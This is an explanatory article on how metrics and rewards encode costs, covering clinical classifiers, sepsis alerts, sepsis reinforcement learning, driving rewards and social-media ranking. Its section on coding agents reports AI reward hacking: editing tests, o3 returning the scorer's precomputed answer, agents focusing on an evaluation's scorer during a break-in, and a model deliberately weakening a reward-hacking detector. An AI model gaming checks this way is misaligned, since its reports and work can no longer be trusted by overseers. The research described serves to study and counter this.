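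Weighted training makes more sense when data are scarce or the model is simple. Lucas Parra and his co-authors showed that applying a threshold to an ordinary model becomes optimal as the data grow, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. A model that is too simple will make some errors, and weights can shift them to where they do less harm. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) reports experiments with only 500 examples from each dataset. Losses that took the severity of each error into account did better than an ordinary loss followed by a search for the best threshold. With more than two classes, the search made the results worse.

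This doesn't contradict Autor and colleagues, who had tens of thousands of X-rays, started from a network already trained on other images, and adjusted its predictions by formula instead of searching for a threshold.

Costs can also differ from case to case. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes multiplying each training example's loss by the cost of getting that example wrong, while leaving the threshold at 0.5. This could help when the costs are known for past cases but not for new ones. If the clinic already knows a delay would be worse for a patient who lives alone, it can use a lower threshold for her instead.

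A developer with plenty of data can try both methods with one extra training run. If the weights are applied afterwards, the developer can adjust them by changing only the formula. A developer who trains with weights shouldn't show the outputs to doctors as probabilities, because an output of 0.92 would mean a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia.

### What accuracy and AUROC leave out

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. If 5 in 100 messages are urgent, a model that never flags anything is 95 per cent accurate. A second model that catches four of the five and raises 15 false alarms is only 84 per cent accurate. But if missing an urgent message does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the first model does as much harm as 45 false alarms, and the second as much as 9 + 15 = 24. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) corrects accuracy by weighting each case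 by the harm of getting it wrong. Weighted this way, the first model scores 68 per cent and the second 83 per cent.

Medical studies more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking of cases, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged, although a clinic with a fixed threshold would start missing patients. It also combines results from all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *Beyond validation loss* (Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.90. Counting only the thresholds that give a false alarm to fewer than 10 per cent of healthy people reverses their order, with the first model scoring 0.77 and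 the second 0.82.

Net benefit puts the costs back into the evaluation. For n patients, it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and t is the probability at which a decision-maker would just be willing to act. Under the cost rule, t/(1 − t) equals C_FP/C_FN, so the formula converts false alarms into an equivalent number of missed cases. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of t, moving the model's threshold along with t, and compares the model with acting on everybody and acting on nobody.

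### A sepsis alert in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that alerts staff to patients at risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at several health systems, including Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, then tested the model on their own patients, and it did much worse. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled such tests, covering 922,754 patient records, and found an AUROC of 0.65. In two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the alert caught too few cases and was no better than a random alert at avoiding false alarms.

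One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so she may learn little from the alert. Another is that the chosen label didn't match a clinical definition of sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It beat the first version at every site. To compare sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the alert caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

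Their figures are enough to calculate net benefit. At the University of Michigan, 41 in every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. The alert caught 60 per cent of these, or 24.6. Of the patients it flagged, 13 per cent had sepsis, which implies about 165 false positives. If the hospital is willing to check nine patients needlessly to catch one case, t is 0.1 and t/(1 − t) is 1/9. The net benefit per 1,000 visits is then 24.6 − 165/9 ≈ 6, equivalent to catching six cases with no false alarms. The table repeats the calculation for the other sites.

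| Health system | AUROC | Sepsis per 1,000 visits | Caught | False positives | Net benefit per 1,000 at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 41 | 25 | 165 | 6 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 64 | 38 | 109 | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 35 | 21 | 63 | 14 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 18 | 11 | 43 | 6 |

MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but the alert does no more good there than at Michigan, mainly because fewer of its patients have sepsis. Whether to use the alert also depends on how many needless checks staff will accept. At Michigan, the alert is the best choice only if staff would accept between about 7 and about 48 needless checks for each case caught. Below that range the hospital would do better without the alert, and above it the hospital would do better to check everybody, because the alert misses 40 per cent of cases. A decision curve shows such a range directly.

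The calculation assumes that staff were unaware of every case caught. When Wong and colleagues counted only warnings that came before doctors had ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The analysis also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

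It also counts each patient once, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays both by patient and by prediction. The second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one when counted by prediction. Part of the difference arises because patients without sepsis typically left within hours. Their highest score therefore came from far fewer predictions, which makes a false alarm less likely in the count by patient.

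When they counted predictions, Wong and colleagues got better AUROCs, between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. They had tuned the model to each site, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general version and averaged results hour by hour. Both studies found that the great majority of individual alerts are false. Neither measured whether the alerts improved patients' health.

### Choosing a metric for the clinical task

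*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 29 researchers discussed obstacles to trustworthy medical AI. The participants thought that detecting a disease, ranking patients and summarising records needed different metrics, and that only studies comparing care with and without a tool could show whether it helped patients. They pointed to Metrics Reloaded, a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, as a step towards choosing better metrics. Developers who follow it describe their problem in a structured way, including what they need to find and which errors matter, before they choose a metric.

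Suppose a scan shows one tumour that covers 10,000 pixels and another that covers 100. Developers often score tumour-outlining software by overlap, for example with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the software's outlines and the correct ones, divided by the sum of their areas. Software that outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the small one scores 2 × 10,000 / (10,000 + 10,100) ≈ 0.995. That may be fine for a surgeon who wants the outline of the large tumour, but for an oncologist who needs to know whether the cancer has spread, a count of tumours found would be a better metric, because the software missed one of the two.

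A clinical metric can also help developers decide when to stop training. They usually compute the loss on separate validation cases and keep the version with the lowest value. Delahunt and colleagues compared this method with using clinical metrics for a model that identifies twin pregnancies from ultrasound videos taken without a trained sonographer. The project allowed the model to flag at most 10 per cent of single pregnancies as twins. Validation loss was lowest after 22 passes through the training data, but the share of twins found within that limit kept rising until pass 29, and the area under the relevant part of the curve until pass 39. The later versions also separated the scores of twin and single pregnancies more widely.

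The two measures can disagree because log loss heavily penalises a few confident mistakes. By pass 35 the model gave very low scores to twins in early pregnancy, which are hard to detect, and separated the remaining cases better. That makes the model better for a clinic that sees women later in pregnancy but worse for one that sees them early. Such a model may also need recalibrating before anyone reads its scores as probabilities.

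In another experiment, Delahunt and colleagues worked on a device that detects parasitic worms in blood by their movement. If the blood clots, the worms stop moving and the device can miss an infection, so they built a model to detect clotting from seven images per patient. They tuned its settings to classify either single images or patients. Image-level and patient-level performance were uncorrelated across settings, and tuning for patients gave much better patient-level results. However, both experiments report results on the same validation cases used to make the choices, so the selected options may have scored well partly by chance. Testing on new patients would give a fairer comparison.

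### Scoring radiology reports

Language models can now draft radiology reports, and developers often score a draft by its similarity to a radiologist's report. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such metrics on 400 pairs of reports. A language model created each pair by rewriting an original report with one kind of change, and clinicians checked the result. Half of the changes were dangerous, such as turning a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm one. The others were harmless, such as calling an opacity "behind the heart on the left side" instead of "left retrocardiac". A good metric should give low scores to reports with dangerous changes and high scores to those with harmless ones.

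| Metric | What it compares | Dangerous changes | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Shared words and phrases | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning, estimated by a language model | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| RadGraph-F1 | Medical findings and the relations between them | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| CheXbert-F1 | Labels for 14 chest conditions | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | Clinically significant errors found by a language model | 74.3 | 74.8 |

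Seven of the nine metrics gave higher average scores to the dangerous changes than to the harmless ones. The exceptions were CheXbert-F1 and GREEN, and their differences were small. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers kept most of the surrounding text in the dangerous pairs and deliberately removed much of it from the harmless ones, so the dangerous pairs had more words in common. The size of the gaps therefore doesn't show how the metrics would rank ordinary drafts, but the test does show that the amount of shared text can outweigh a serious error in a metric's score.

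A smaller test, with four reports at each of five levels of severity, had a similar result. All the metrics gave higher scores to reports with one dangerous error than to reports with harmless inaccuracies. Scores rose again when a report contradicted itself, probably because a contradiction can be a single added sentence. A model trained to score well on such a metric can gain more from copying a radiologist's usual phrasing than from getting the size of a tumour right.

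Agreement with radiologists is the usual check on these metrics, but radiologists often disagree with each other. Li, Li and colleagues analyzed an existing dataset in which six radiologists had counted the significant errors in generated reports. The average correlation between their counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of reports. The dataset doesn't record why a radiologist considered an error significant. Developers would come closer to measuring the harm of each error if radiologists also recorded which treatment or follow-up it would have changed.

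## Rewards written as programs for treatment, driving and software agents

A clinic that sorts messages makes one decision about each, so it can assign a penalty to each error. A doctor treating a severe infection makes dozens of linked decisions, and if the patient dies, it may be impossible to tell which one was wrong. Reinforcement learning can handle such problems because it learns from a score for what happens and doesn't need a correct answer for every step. Designers often write that score by hand, as a formula or an automatic check.

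### Weights, discounts and bonuses

If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each reward is usually a weighted sum of several terms, such as speed, comfort and safety.

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to turn across traffic. Its designers subtract 1 point for each second of delay and W points for a collision. Turning now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, while waiting 20 seconds for a bigger gap carries almost none. Turning now therefore loses W/1,000 points on average, and waiting loses about 20. If W is 100,000, turning now loses 100 points on average, so the best action is to wait. If W is 10,000, it loses only 10, so the best action is to turn now. A designer who chose 10,000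 because it seemed large would have trained the car to drive dangerously.

The discount can reverse a decision too. Suppose extra fluid would raise a patient's blood pressure today, which earns 2 points, but lower her chance of survival by 3 percentage points. Survival earns 100 points 18 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the loss counts as 3 × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 2.5 points, so the best action is to withhold the fluid. With γ = 0.95, it counts as only 1.2, so the best action is to give it. Shorter steps can also reverse the decision. If each step lasts one hour instead of four, the outcome is 72 steps away, and the loss counts as only 1.5 points even with γ = 0.99.

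When the only reward comes at the end, an untrained policy may almost never reach it, so it has little to learn from. Designers therefore add shaping bonuses, which are extra rewards for apparent progress, but these can reward the wrong behaviour. A car that earns a point for every 100 metres it moves closer to its destination, and loses none for driving away, can collect points forever by driving in circles.

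In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the potential is zero at the end of every trip, the discounted bonuses along any route from a starting state s₁ add up to −Φ(s₁), so they don't change how the routes rank.

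### A reward for surviving sepsis

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning to look for better doses. They grouped patients' measurements from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital into 750 states. Every four hours, their "AI Clinician" recommends one of 25 combinations of the two treatments. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards and a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

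Critics of the paper had stressed the importance of avoiding low blood pressure, and a reward based on blood pressure could be given every few hours. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that survival is what matters to patients. They cited trials in which different blood pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and evidence that improving short-term measures such as urine output can worsen survival. Their argument seems right, but rewarding only survival means using a single number to evaluate up to 18 decisions.

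Trying an unproven policy on patients would be dangerous, so the researchers estimated its results from records of what doctors had done. They gave each patient a weight,

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ),

which compares how probable the patient's actual treatments aₜ are under the new policy and under the doctors' own. They then averaged the outcomes using these weights. On 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, the AI Clinician had an estimated value of 84.5 and the doctors 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones.

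These results look too good. Without the discount, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 8 per cent of patients die, and the discount makes the figure lower still. In the hospitals' records, 16.4 per cent died. Adjusting two existing treatments would therefore have to save at least half of the patients who died, yet the researchers themselves say that no new treatment tried in at least ten years had reduced sepsis deaths.

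A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had shown in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how both kinds of evidence can mislead. The group, which included Komorowski and two of his co-authors, trained a similar system on the same Boston database and set aside 3,855 patients for testing. On average, only 25 of these patients had a weight above zero.

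Each patient's weight is a product across steps, so a zero at any step makes the whole weight zero. A policy that recommends a single treatment at each step gives zero probability to every other, so a patient counts only if the doctors' choices matched the policy's at every step. If doctors agree with the policy 70 per cent of the time, about 24 per cent of patients match over 4 steps, but only 1 per cent over 13. The patients who remain therefore tend to have had short stays. In the experiment, they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients.

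One version of the method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all others, including the doctors'. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who had needed neither treatment and were healthier to begin with.

The link between matching doses and low mortality was no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses and got the expected U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the doses that survivors received.

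The AI Clinician's designers ruled out treatments that doctors had rarely chosen for patients in the same state. This matters because Gottesman and colleagues had seen policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients because the data contained few examples of the harm this does. For the evaluation, the designers also assumed that the policy would depart from its recommendation 1 per cent of the time, so that no patient's weight was zero. But this 1 per cent is spread over 24 alternatives, so a single mismatch still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, other things being equal.

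In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that the AI Clinician recommended higher doses of vasopressors on average than doctors gave, so a bias in favour of doing nothing could not explain its score. That is a fair answer to one objection, but the more a policy differs from what doctors do, the fewer matching patients there are to judge it by. Komorowski and colleagues also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

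### Newer treatment policies

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examines when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors may add when the first, norepinephrine, isn't enough. It uses data on 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to ICU Management & Practice (2025), the researchers trained the model to maximise both survival and stable circulation, so the reward combined a final outcome with short-term signs.

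The model recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients, while doctors had given it to 31 per cent. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five. Patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendations had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). Jason Lesnick, who summarised the study for emergency doctors, found it fascinating but would not change his practice because of it. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant effect on mortality, which is one reason for caution.

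A hidden difference between the patients could explain the result. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, illustrates this with an E-value of 1.46. At that value, an unrecorded factor that made both the treatment and the outcome about 1.46 times as likely would be enough to produce the association, even if vasopressin did nothing. Such a factor is easy to imagine in intensive care, for example a doctor's impression of how the patient looks.

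The small number of matching patients also remains a problem. *Smart Imitator* (2025) compared several methods of learning sepsis treatment from doctors' imperfect decisions. The effective sample size, roughly the number of patients an estimate depends on, was 37,915 for the doctors' own policy and between 80 and 1,266 for the learned ones. The policy with the best estimated value had 860, which is far more than 25 but still about 2 per cent of the doctors' figure.

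Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, attribute overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations in earlier work to the lack of a standard procedure, and propose one. They tested it in a simulation based on one hospital's past records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained their policy on one database and validated it on another. Neither study used its policy to treat patients.

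### Would the reward rather crash?

A designer can find some faults in a reward before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight sanity checks for rewards and applies them to 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail.

The most revealing check compares trajectories, which are complete records of what a car did on a trip. The designer picks two trajectories that people would rank the same way, then adds up the reward for each to see whether the formula gives the same ranking. The researchers compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed earned the higher reward.

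For example, suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts C points for a collision, and the trip is 10 km long. The parked car gets 0. With C = 3, the car that crashes halfway gets 5 − 3 = 2 points, more than the parked car. With C = 20, it gets −15, less than the parked car, so the reward passes the check.

But C = 20 is still far too low. A car that completes six 10 km trips out of ten and crashes halfway through the other four earns 6 × 10 + 4 × (5 − 20) = 0, the same as staying parked. It has driven 80 km and crashed four times, or once every 20 km. With this formula, driving earns zero when the car averages one collision every C kilometres, so a designer who wants at least 100,000 km between collisions needs a penalty of at least 100,000.

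Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine papers and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would score higher by driving than by parking. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. But no plausible correction would eliminate a 2,000-fold difference.

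A car with a huge collision penalty may learn never to move, since early in training nearly every trip ends in a crash. The researchers suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final policy has to perform well under the true reward.

The other six checks look for less direct signs of trouble.

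| What to look for | What the researchers found or gave as an example |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee of safety | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, for instance by rewarding a car for staying in the middle of its lane |
| Loopholes that a policy can learn | A racing car kept to the centre of the track even when another line was faster |
| Missing outcomes | Without a term for comfort, a car may accelerate and brake harshly |
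| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both include the damage to the car |
| Tuning by trial and error | All eight teams that described their design process had done this |
| Incomplete descriptions | Only 1 of 10 papers fully specified the reward, discount, step length and stopping conditions |

Shaping was risky because it rewarded good drivers' habits rather than the results of their driving. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The survey covers academic work up to about 2020, so it gives little information about the software in cars now on the road. The trajectory check takes only a few calculations, though, and a designer can use it in any field where people agree that one outcome is worse than another.

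### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Designers commonly write a reward, train a policy on it, and change the reward if they dislike what the policy does. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that 92 per cent of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way. They suspected that a reward designed this way might suit only the algorithm used during its design, much as a model can overfit its training data.

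They tested this in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true scores they led to. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, gave a correlation of 0.11. When they compared four learning algorithms using 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

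Some of this is noise, because each ranking used only ten training runs per reward, so rewards of similar quality will change places by chance. But the largest differences held up when the researchers repeated those comparisons 1,000 times. With one reward, the average total score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. The intended behaviour was the best policy under 83 per cent of the final rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47 per cent when food and water were as far apart as possible.

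Most participants had rated how good it was to be in each state. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out. Every step there is likely to earn 0.3, while a long walk to the food risks a series of steps at −1. Because training adds up rewards, a mediocre state that lasts can be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned this.

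Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had overfitted by the researchers' definition. That definition was fairly broad, since it counted anyone who had discarded a reward that did much better than the final choice with any one of three standard algorithms. A participant who cared only about her own algorithm could reasonably have made the same choice.

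Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one that states the real goal and is used to judge the result, and another that helps the algorithm learn and can be changed freely. In their experiment, 97 per cent of participants added shaping (extra rewards to guide learning), even though all the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone.

### When the reward is passing a test

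Software seems ideal for hand-written rewards because programmers already write automatic tests for their code. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, might get a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

A pass shows only that the program gave the expected outputs for the inputs tested. Suppose the clinic wants a function that calculates a child's paracetamol dose from their weight, and the tests cover children of 10, 15 and 20 kg. A function that stores those three answers will pass but is useless for a child of 12 kg. An agent with access to the test file could also edit it so that every test passes. This is reward hacking, and a model can do something similar with a written checklist.

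METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, looked for reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It found it in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. One possible reason is that the agent could see the scoring code in the first set. In one task, o3 was asked to make a program faster, but it instead found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned that.

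Counting such cases requires someone to decide what is cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so every pass is cheating. On one version, built from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Real tasks seldom make honest success impossible, so this figure isn't an estimate of cheating in everyday work. Hiding the tests from the agents brought cheating close to zero, but it also removed feedback they could use honestly.

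These rates are for 2025 models. But METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers have widely used to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Tests that reject correct solutions make benchmark scores misleading, and when used in training they make the model less likely to write correct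 programs.

Learning to cheat on tests may affect a model's other behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations that the training had not covered. For example, when asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12 per cent of attempts. Safety training on ordinary conversations made its chat answers look fine, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

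The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They think the model otherwise learns to associate cheating with misbehaviour in general, and that the new instructions weaken this association. The researchers set out to make cheating likely, so the experiment is better evidence of how the problem can arise than of how often it does. The new instructions also don't make the tests any harder to cheat, so a developer who wants working code still has to fix the tests.

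### Keeping a record of the reward

Outsiders can check a reward only if they know what it is, and nine of the ten driving papers did not fully describe theirs. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed a standard document, the Reward Report, that describes what the designers want to optimise and why, which people and institutions the system affects, how the reward works, and how the designers will evaluate and maintain the system. The designers update the report after deployment, because a policy can change the setting in which it operates. The paper includes example reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

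A report on a reward is more useful the more specific it is, though it can't fix a bad reward. For the car in the earlier example, a regulator would learn almost nothing from "we penalise collisions heavily". A useful entry would include the 20-point penalty, the fact that driving then scores higher than parking if the car covers more than 20 km per collision, who chose the number, and what they changed it from.

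## Clicks and ratings as rewards for feeds and chatbots

Developers can reward a coding agent for passing tests, but they have no such test for whether a post was worth reading or a reply was good advice. Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots therefore base much of the reward on people's reactions, which are mostly likes, replies and time spent for feeds, and ratings for chatbots. These reactions are easy to collect and often informative, but people can react strongly to something without being glad they saw it.

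### How a feed ranks posts

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). The software removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates for each user and ranks them. The company earns money from advertising, so it wants people to stay. As a proxy for how well a post will hold someone's attention, the software predicts specific actions and adds them up:

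score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted chance that this user will take a certain action, such as liking the post, and each w is the number of points the company gives that action. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's formula in April 2023 used ten actions, including replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes. In the code Twitter published that spring, a like was worth 0.5 points and a reply 13.5.

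Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For a post that insults her home town, the chances are 2 and 5 per cent. If a like is worth 0.5 points and a reply 13.5, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.24 and the insult scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.69, so she sees the insult first. If a reply were worth 1 point, the photo would score 0.11 and the insult 0.06, so she would see the photo first. With the same predictions, the insult ranks first whenever a reply is worth more than 2.25 points.

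Facebook announced a change of this kind in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" because talking with friends seemed better for people than passively watching videos. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) described internal documents that gave the weights for each interaction. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other.

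Arguments also produce substantial comments. Facebook's own researchers warned of unhealthy effects on politics and news, and political parties in Europe told the company that they had switched to harsher posts because of the new ranking. Staff at one party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. The parties' accounts are weak evidence, because a party that has become more negative has an obvious reason to blame the algorithm.

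A narrower change gives clearer evidence. Facebook once counted an angry emoji as five likes, but cut its weight to zero in 2020. The Washington Post reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that the company's data scientists then found less misinformation and graphic violence in people's feeds, while activity on the site held steady.

### An audit of Twitter

A feed may be full of angry posts because of the ranking formula or because the user follows angry people. Milli and colleagues designed their audit to separate these explanations. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them, while the researchers retrieved the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about each post, such as how angry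 the author seemed and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

The table compares the algorithm's selection with the most recent posts, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
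| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

If ratings of anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would put the average post chosen by the algorithm above about 68 per cent of the most recent posts. The effect on readers' feelings about their opponents was much smaller, and it was measured straight after they read a post, so the study can't show whether it lasted.

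Participants did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the posts each user said they valued most. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's existing views. A company that switched from clicks to survey answers might therefore make its feed less hostile but more one-sided.

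### What engagement gets right

Companies have reasonable grounds for ranking by engagement. They have behavioural data on nearly every post, while few people answer surveys, and those who do may say what they think they ought to want. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that in randomised experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. People presumably spent some of that extra time on posts they were glad to see.

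A chronological feed has drawbacks too. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The change had no significant effect on how polarised they were. Facebook was taking emergency measures against misinformation at the time, which may have made its ordinary feed look better than usual.

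Time on a site reflects both value and habit. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it can look the same in the data as someone who enjoyed it. A company can keep the behavioural data and use surveys to work out what each action means. Suppose users say they want more posts like 50 per cent of those they see, 80 per cent of those they like and 45 per cent of those they reply to. A like is then good evidence that a post was welcome and a reply is slight evidence that it wasn't, so giving replies a large positive weight would be a mistake. Milli and colleagues describe similar earlier research, including a method that uses passive engagement only where it predicts what people say they want.

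Reweighting can't help where people's behaviour conflicts with their values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users and traced the mismatch between the feeds and the users' values to tensions within engagement.

### Ranking by agreement across sides

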